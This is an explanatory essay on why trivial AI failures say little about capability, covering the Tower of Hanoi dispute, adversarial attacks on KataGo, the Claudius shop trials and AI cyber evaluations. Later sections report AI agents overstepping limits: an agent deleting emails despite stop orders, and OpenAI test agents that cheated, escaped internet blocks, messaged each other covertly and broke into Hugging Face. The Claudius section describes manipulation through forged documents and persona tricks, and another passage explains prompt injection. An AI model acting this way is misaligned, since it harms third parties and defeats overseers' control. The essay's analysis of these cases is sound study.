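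Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the critics' argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. They accept that a failure can be a good reason to doubt a capacity, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity intact. Miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" has such an explanation, because the model has no direct access to letters, and they compare the mistake to a limit of perception. Two of the four philosophers work at Google, which sells language models, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority. They acknowledge that the argument is limited, since they say only that an isolated failure is rarely decisive. A pattern of failures that persists after researchers have removed the likely obstacles could still count against a capacity.

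### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Many commentators took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

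One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on one of them. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

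T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the work. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023, and fifteen need 32,767.

The Apple researchers asked the models to list every move. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so it could not have passed even if it had understood the puzzle perfectly. A grader who sees only an incomplete list cannot tell whether the model ran out of tokens or reasoned badly.

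Alex Lawsen raised this objection within days in a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed an Anthropic model as co-author. He pointed out that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list would be too long. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models he tried did very well. The test was small, and the models may have remembered the program, which appears in many textbooks. Even if they worked it out, that doesn't show they could carry out thousands of steps themselves without a mistake.

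His other objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who can be left together. Apple's larger versions used a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The researchers had marked models as failing these unsolvable puzzles, so those results are worthless as evidence about reasoning.

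Much of the other evidence still holds. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks. At ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the token limit even if the model writes it once while reasoning and again in its answer. The models also began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. On the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, Claude went wrong after about four.

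The word "collapse" may still exaggerate what happened. A solution counted as correct only if every move was right, and small error rates compound over a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves an n-disk puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.999, it would solve the puzzle 77 per cent of the time with eight disks, 36 per cent with ten and less than 2 per cent with twelve. Real errors are not independent, and this calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. But it shows that accuracy can fall steeply even if there is no puzzle size at which the model stops being able to reason.

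Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated part of the work in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because puzzles of that size are solvable only with a boat that holds at least four people, and a simple routine then solves them: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the steps repeat.

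Both sides were therefore partly right. The impossible puzzles and the longest lists showed nothing about reasoning, but the failures at eight to ten disks showed that those 2025 models could not reliably follow a simple procedure for hundreds of steps. This weakness is real but narrower than the title of Apple's paper suggests.

### Accuracy that misleads in both directions

If performance can differ from competence, the same test might overrate a model under some conditions and underrate it under others. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. One of the researchers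 is Melanie Mitchell, whose work often supports the critics.

The researchers asked three reasoning models for the finished grid and the rule they had applied. They judged by hand whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. These numbers were arbitrary labels that the researchers used to turn the grids into text. The rule worked for all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

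The researchers presented every puzzle both as text and as images. The table gives the results when the AI systems could also write and run Python programs.

| | Correct grids from text | Share of those grids that rest on another rule or a wrong one | Correct grids from images | Intended rule found from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
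| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy overstated the models' abstract reasoning when they worked from text and understated it when they worked from images. With text, OpenAI's o3 beat the human average of 73 per cent, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came from a rule that missed the intended concept. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, four times as often in Gemini's case. They often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, which has little to do with understanding "above and below".

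The comparison with people is less certain. Only about 7 per cent of people's correct grids came from an unintended or wrong rule, but the researchers could not classify another 19 per cent. If all of those had also missed the concept, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's 27 per cent. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points. People also saw only pictures, so colour numbers could not distract them.

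A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, so the researchers checked whether the grid matched the rule. It did in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. But when they ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half of the cases. A single answer, correct or not, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle.

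### When "it could have done it" is an excuse

The main objection to this view is that a defender could use it to claim that a model can do anything, and blame the prompt whenever it fails. If a model has a capability as long as it succeeds under some conditions, and there is no end to the prompts one could try, then no number of failures can prove that the capability is missing.

The reply is that anyone who claims a model has a hidden ability has to name a condition that masks it, change that condition, and show that the model then succeeds. The infant researchers did this by testing babies' knowledge of gravity in a way that required no control of the hands. Lampinen did it by adding examples to the prompt. In the ConceptARC study, access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent at the same level of reasoning effort. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, the claim about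 output limits was specific enough to test, and it explains the failures at 15 disks but not those at eight.

The changed condition also must not solve the task for the model. If a prompt contains the answer, the model will succeed only by copying it. Harding and Sharadin's test can detect this, because a model that copies won't respond properly when someone changes the question.

It's harder to tell whether a tool or instruction removes an obstacle or supplies part of the ability. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb's group answered that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible,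 since counting seems separate from seeing an analogy. But they note that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the scrambled alphabet. If that is part of what we mean by solving the analogy, the tool supplies some of the missing competence. An experiment can show that the tool helps, but it can't settle how we should define the ability.

The short prompt that corrected Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the car wash question raises the same problem, because noticing the relevant fact without help may be part of the ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* similarly suggests that GPT models may be able to make the inferences needed to reason about other people's thoughts, but don't make them spontaneously when the situation is uncertain.

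Asking how much effort it takes to bring out a capability can make such disputes less absolute. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring that effort by how much extra training a model needs before it succeeds. If a little is enough, the model probably had most of the ability already. A capability that appears only after a long search for the right prompt may be real, but few users will benefit from it.

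Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular deployment. Researchers can vary almost every condition, but someone who uses a chatbot through an app can usually change only the wording of the question, because the company has fixed the rest, including which tools the model has. Husk, for example, could not give OpenAI's voice model a timer. For someone choosing a product, a test under the product's own conditions is more useful than proof that the model could succeed under better ones.

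## The view that simple tricks reveal weak reliability and security

Some critics accept that a model has an ability but still object to relying on it. They ask how often the model makes mistakes and whether someone could talk it into doing something it shouldn't. They see a trivial failure as a sign of what a malicious user could do.

Their argument depends on who chooses the inputs. A test score is an average over inputs that nobody picked to cause trouble. If P(x) is how often an input x turns up and e(x) is the chance that the system fails on it, the average failure rate is

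Σ P(x) e(x)

An input that almost never turns up adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the system fails on it every time. But someone who wants a failure looks for the input with the highest e(x) and uses it as often as they like. Their failure rate is

max e(x), over the inputs they can find.

A system that fails on one request in a million is very reliable on average, but an attacker who knows that request can make it fail every time. A thousand successes on ordinary requests are good evidence of average reliability but weak evidence about the worst case, so one repeatable trick can matter more than all of them. Randomness in a model's answers gives little protection, because an attacker who can retry freely will repeat a trick that works one time in ten until it succeeds.

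### A Go program that loses to a novice

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores where the promising moves might lead. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

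Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When planning ahead, it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it could not see the network's parameters, and it had to play legal moves. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or one that searched more.

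A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by tricking KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because the trick worked only under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a weakness that doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

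The new adversary first lets KataGo take a huge lead. It leaves a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until quite late with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

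David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Such rings are rare in normal games, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games. KataGo did better at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. When the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search a billion visits in each, it chose a losing move in all five. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

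Yet the adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to ordinary amateurs because its plan only works on an opponent that misjudges rings. A person sees the threat and answers it, which leaves the adversary far behind because of the poor moves it made to set the trap.

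People can learn the trick because it is a general plan that doesn't require memorising a sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the plan without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

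A match in July 2026 shows how large an advantage the trick gives. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after months of preparation. Shin received a head start of two stones, and he said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently on those terms. The newspaper describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game and mentions no trick. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing well, while an amateur who knew the trick could give KataGo nine extra stones and still win. The comparison is rough because KataGo had changed a good deal since Pelrine's games.

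### Attempts to repair the weakness

People can easily tell a novice how to defend against this attack, but KataGo, a superhuman program, remained vulnerable after training against it. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where an attack on a ring was under way. This seemed to have worked by May 2023, when the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

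*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two new ones. The first new repair alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so if local processing caused the blind spot, the transformer should not have had it.

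The table shows how often an adversary won by capturing rings after training against each version.

| Version of the Go program | Games won by the adversary | Visits per move by the Go program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 97% | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
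| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows can't be used to rank the repairs, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs did different amounts of search. But they all show KataGo learning to resist the attacks in its training and then losing to a new variant. The variants differ in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person defending against them. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. An adversary exploiting it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

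The repairs did make attacks require more computing power. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually give full protection. Their evidence therefore shows that the weakness is hard to remove, but not whether someone with more resources could remove it.

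Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *ResTNet*, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary's success fell from 70 to 24 per cent in games that began from 24 prepared ring positions. But this was a test against an existing attacker, and the other repairs had also looked good until someone retrained the attacker against them.

KataGo itself switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. In its log, the project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but the log has no entry on rings. The earlier experiment is a reason to doubt that the new design alone removes the weakness, but it isn't proof, because Tseng and colleagues used a weaker program and acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

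The Go results refute the assumption that a system good enough to beat every human must be hard to fool. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) conclude that worst-case robustness lags behind average-case ability, and they consider it unwise to use AI systems where security is critical. That conclusion goes well beyond Go, and Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. They had picked KataGo because they expected it to be hard to fool, since it was superhuman by a wide margin and had learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to beat it. Language models have had much less practice against opponents but have learned from a far wider range of material, so we can't infer from the Go results how easily they will fall for a trick.

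### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested one on something closer to everyday work. For about a month in the spring of 2025, the model, which staff called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, and talked to customers on Slack, the office chat service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

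According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It had begun stocking metal cubes after one employee asked for one as a joke, and it sold them at a loss. When someone pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if they were nearly all of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

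Claudius also made mistakes that lost the shop money when no customer was pressuring it. One customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about 15 dollars online, and Claudius missed the easy sale by saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models and better tools. Claudius could now look up what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the compulsory checks and little to the chief executive, which approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

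Better models and stricter procedures had improved the new version of Claudius at ordinary trading, but customers could still mislead it because it too readily accepted what people told it. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead, until someone pointed out that American law forbids trade in onion futures. It offered an employee work as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. After a dubious vote, it accepted for a time that an employee had become chief executive.

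Late in 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* tested Claudius in its newsroom more harshly than Anthropic's employees had. Joanna Stern described the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars*. One reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then made everything free for a while. Another told it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and it set its prices to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

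Anthropic then installed the updated version along with the chief executive. The new version at first refused discounts and odd requests. But the reporter returned with forged documents, according to which the company existed to spread fun and its board had suspended the chief executive's powers. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made the goods free again. The trial ended more than $1,000 in the red.

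The newsroom trial was entertainment as well as a test, and the reporters had nothing to lose. Nobody tested a human shopkeeper over the same month for comparison, although few people would make errors such as claiming to be a Soviet vending machine. In Anthropic's own account, the updated system looked profitable when its customers were colleagues who mostly wanted snacks. The newsroom trial showed that it failed when the people choosing the inputs were trying to break it.

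Attackers can use the same weakness to do more than get free snacks. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always distinguish the two. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model may follow it when it reads that text for its user. Developers train models to resist such instructions and add filters around them, which makes attacks harder, much as the repairs did for KataGo. A successful attack can do more harm through an agent that can spend money or send messages than through a chatbot that only answers questions.

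### Reliability when nobody is attacking

A system can also be unreliable without an enemy. Most published scores don't show this, because they report how often a model succeeds on one attempt, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. Someone who hands over a daily task needs it to succeed every time. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the two measures for k attempts are

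chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that every attempt succeeds = pᵏ

If an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, it has an almost 100 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 43 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight. The first probability measures capability and the second measures reliability.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues used the stricter measure in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent for a simulated shop or airline. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. In the shop, it succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Current models do much better on tests of this kind, but the important question is still how much lower a model scores when it must succeed on every attempt.

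An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. One agent might always succeed on 60 per cent of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task. Both score 60 per cent on a single attempt. If they attempt each task eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on 60 per cent of the tasks, and the second on less than 2 per cent. The first agent is far more useful because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

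The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, with several colleagues, develop this idea in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026). Drawing on the engineering of safety-critical systems, they divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing on repeated attempts, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes in the task or its surroundings. Predictability is whether people can tell in advance when it will fail, and safety is how bad the failures are. Across a range of models tested on two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen a good deal. The study doesn't cover the strongest models of the following summer and autumn.

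Measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do, also show this gap. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In May 2026, this was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only about 3 hours at a success rate of 80 per cent. The 16-hour figure is a minimum because METR has too few tasks of that length to measure further.

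Even 80 per cent is a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR's curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half of the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 16 hours and the 80 per cent point is 3 hours, b is about 0.83. The same curve would then give 90 per cent success at a little over an hour and 99 per cent at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish the last figure, and with good reason, since a handful of faulty tasks could change it a lot. But the calculation shows how quickly the usable length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

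The curve also rests on the assumption that short tasks are easy. Counting the Es in "seventeen" takes a person seconds, yet OpenAI's voice model got it wrong. A long time horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle every small step.

### Weaknesses that nobody exploits

An obvious objection is that a weakness does no harm until someone uses it. Players and professionals worked with KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues found the trick, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited it in that time. KataGo remained an excellent tool for analysing ordinary games, because they hardly ever contain the rings that cause it to fail. Similarly, people reasonably use front-door locks even though an expert can easily pick most of them. On this argument, a company should look at its actual losses rather than the cleverest trick anyone has filmed.

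The objection is sound for many uses. When someone asks a chatbot for recipe ideas, nobody in the conversation is trying to make it fail. Where errors do little harm and are easy to notice, average performance is roughly what matters. Even Claudius could be profitable as long as most of its customers acted in good faith.

But the absence of attacks so far is weak evidence about what will happen when people can make money from them. Nobody earned much by beating a free Go program, whereas every customer of a shop would like a lower price. A weakness that is hard to find may also need to be found only once. The adversary that beat KataGo needed more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but Pelrine could learn its method from the game records, and other players then used it against several other strong programs. A trick that works on a widely used chatbot can spread the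 same way, and it works on every copy of the model, whereas a customer who fools one human clerk has to start again with the next.

An AI system can also be the attacker. Developers often train one AI system on the ratings of another. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the system giving the ratings has a blind spot, training will reward the other system for finding it, even if nobody intended this. Because this kind of training searches for weaknesses, developers can't assume they will go unfound.

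How much a weakness matters therefore depends on what someone could gain by exploiting it and what the system can do. Even when a business can't repair the model, it can limit what the system can do by capping discounts, requiring a person to approve large orders, and keeping the agent away from documents that strangers can edit. These limits reduce the labour the agent saves, and any comparison between the agent and a human employee should account for that.

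## The view that a system that fails silly tests can still be dangerous

People who conclude from trivial failures that AI is harmless are usually joking, but some are partly serious. In *Relax, humans! Here’s why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*, the journalist Jonathan Margolis describes asking ChatGPT how many blades of grass grow on a football pitch. It answered 140 billion, and when he asked again, between 150 million and 500 million or more. Other chatbots gave figures from 250 million to 5 billion. Using a calculator and a turf supplier's website, Margolis estimated 1.4 to 2.1 billion. He knew of a popular book predicting that AI will wipe out humanity, but wrote that he would remain unconvinced until AI gave consistent answers about the grass.

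DeepSeek, Grok and Google's AI all came close to his figure, so the chatbots did better than he suggests. But even if they had all answered 140 billion, his conclusion would also depend on the assumption that any system able to do serious harm could do this sum. That is roughly true of people, because someone able to bring down a power grid can usually multiply. The failures described earlier show that it is a poor guide to language models, which don't acquire skills in the order people do.

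*What is an AI 'agent', how can it 'go rogue'*, from the Irish news site The Journal, opens with an imagined reader who finds their chatbot unimpressive and wonders why everyone is so afraid. It replies that the worry is about agents, which pursue a goal on their own, and not the chatbots on people's phones. This distinction is helpful but too simple, since the same language model can power both.

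The argument against Margolis's inference is that the harm a system can do depends on its strongest skills, how often it can try, and what it is connected to. Failing a silly test matters only if the harm would require the skill the system lacked.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Computer security is a good example because researchers can measure a harmful skill directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude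 Opus 4.6.

A score of 30 per cent would be a fail in most exams. But an attacker needs to get in only once, and if each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. But even at 7 per cent, an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting in.

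In later AISI tests, a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's July voice product, which miscounted the Es in "seventeen", passes its harder questions to GPT-5.5. It was therefore connected to a model that could take over a simulated company network, although it doesn't give users the tools and network access that such an attack requires.

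The figure of 97 per cent depends on failure costing the attacker nothing. That was true in AISI's simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose instead that after each failed attempt, defenders lock the attacker out with probability d. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the attacker keeps trying until they get in or get locked out, their chance of success is

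p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 30 per cent and d is 50 per cent, this is 46 per cent, however many attempts the attacker is prepared to make. The attacker can move on to another network, and will probably prefer one that nobody is watching. AISI concludes from its first tests that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but that the tests don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

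Retrying makes an unreliable ability dangerous, but it doesn't help if the attempts aren't independent. A model that lacks a skill an attack requires will fail the thousandth time as it did the first.

### Dual-use technology and false alarms

A *dual-use technology* serves both beneficial and harmful ends. AISI applies the term to AI's skills in computer security, because a model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for a defender. The computer scientist Cal Newport, though sceptical of alarm about AI, says the same of AI coding tools in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*. This weakens the view that AI is useful but too stupid to be dangerous, because anyone who trusts a coding tool to find security flaws in their own software already accepts that it has much of the skill needed to find flaws in someone else's.

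The comparison with older dual-use technologies also suggests that a powerful system can malfunction in trivial ways. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet launch. Fighter planes took off, as did the American president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and stood down after a few minutes. The false warning came from a training tape simulating a war, which had got into the live warning system.

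On 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and made no sense. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines. The cause this time was a failed chip worth less than a dollar. The warning system continually sent test messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip had replaced some zeros with twos.

A country with such computers could still cause destruction, because its missiles worked regardless of what the screens showed. The malfunctions were also dangerous, because the screens informed people who might have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The kind of miscount that is funny when a comedian asks a phone about the letter E is a hazard in a system that counts missiles.

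AI agents have malfunctioned in this way on a small scale. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), Summer Yue, who leads work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. Instead, it deleted hundreds of messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to her computer to shut it down. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* mentions 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents, during research and testing, put users' images on outside websites. The article argues that misunderstandings matter more as agents gain access to people's accounts.

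Il Foglio reports that in July 2026 attackers with suspected links to China used OpenClaw and other freely available tools to break into Taiwanese government systems, compromising 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel files. OpenClaw can run on different language models, so the model that ignored Yue may not be one that helped the attackers. Still, anyone who judged OpenClaw by what happened to Yue's inbox would have badly underestimated what other people could do with it.

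The analogy with weapons fails on ability, which is in dispute for AI but was not for nuclear weapons. Physicists knew how powerful those weapons were because governments had exploded hundreds of them, and a bad chip in a warning system could not cast doubt on that. AI's silly mistakes come from the same kind of system whose ability is in dispute, so they could be evidence, perhaps weak evidence, that the ability isn't there. The NORAD alarms show that a powerful system can malfunction in stupid ways, but not that any particular AI system is powerful. Showing that would take direct tests, such as AISI's, or an incident.

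### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI released the voice model that counted two Es in "seventeen". Gizmodo also reported a complaint that the model kept saying "mhm" and "yeah" while people talked and couldn't be made to stop. On the day of the release, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security tests regained internet access, which the company had tried to block. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

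OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, shared what they discovered, and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and, a day later, connected it with the Hugging Face break-in.

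An investigation by METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Early accounts made the attack sound smaller. The mid-August version of MIT Horizon's *Recent Developments* (2026), for example, describes a single agent that inferred that Hugging Face held the key to its test.

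The voice model and the research model were different systems, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the research model could count letters. The events of that week show that silly failures in one of a company's products are a poor guide to what its strongest model can do, but they aren't an example of a single system both failing a silly test and doing serious harm.

The agents' mistake about how they would be graded prolonged the harm. Most of them had already got the answer their test required by cheating. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and believed that the grading program would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents attacked Hugging Face for "no improvement on evaluation score". They also got in each other's way, and some ignored other agents' requests to pause. A more sensible group of agents might have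 stopped sooner.

Newport, who wrote before these reports came out, thinks the news coverage was overblown. In his account, nothing "went rogue": OpenAI built a system for hacking, the language model produced an odd plan, and nobody was supervising closely enough to stop it. He concludes that most people have little to worry about. His explanation seems largely right, but it doesn't support that conclusion. If unpredictable plans and weak supervision are enough to cause a break-in, an AI system doesn't need malice or good judgement to be dangerous. The later reports also make it harder to see the episode as one odd plan, since hundreds of agents took part and some reasoned that they were probably exceeding their instructions.

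OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It sells AI and so has some interest in describing its models as powerful, but it also had to admit that it had lost control of them, and METR's investigation was independent. Michael Siegel, who directs cybersecurity research at MIT's business school, told MIT Horizon that this was one limited experiment, supposedly under tight control, while companies are talking about deploying "millions and millions of agents". Rare accidents become likely at that scale. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something destructive on each task, the chance that it happens at least once in a million tasks is 63 per cent.

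### Plans that need every step to work

The arithmetic can also favour the people who doubt the danger. If a plan has 100 steps, each step works 99 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins everything, the plan succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If errors are independent, a system with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe usually involve long plans, so a system that makes frequent silly mistakes might never finish one.

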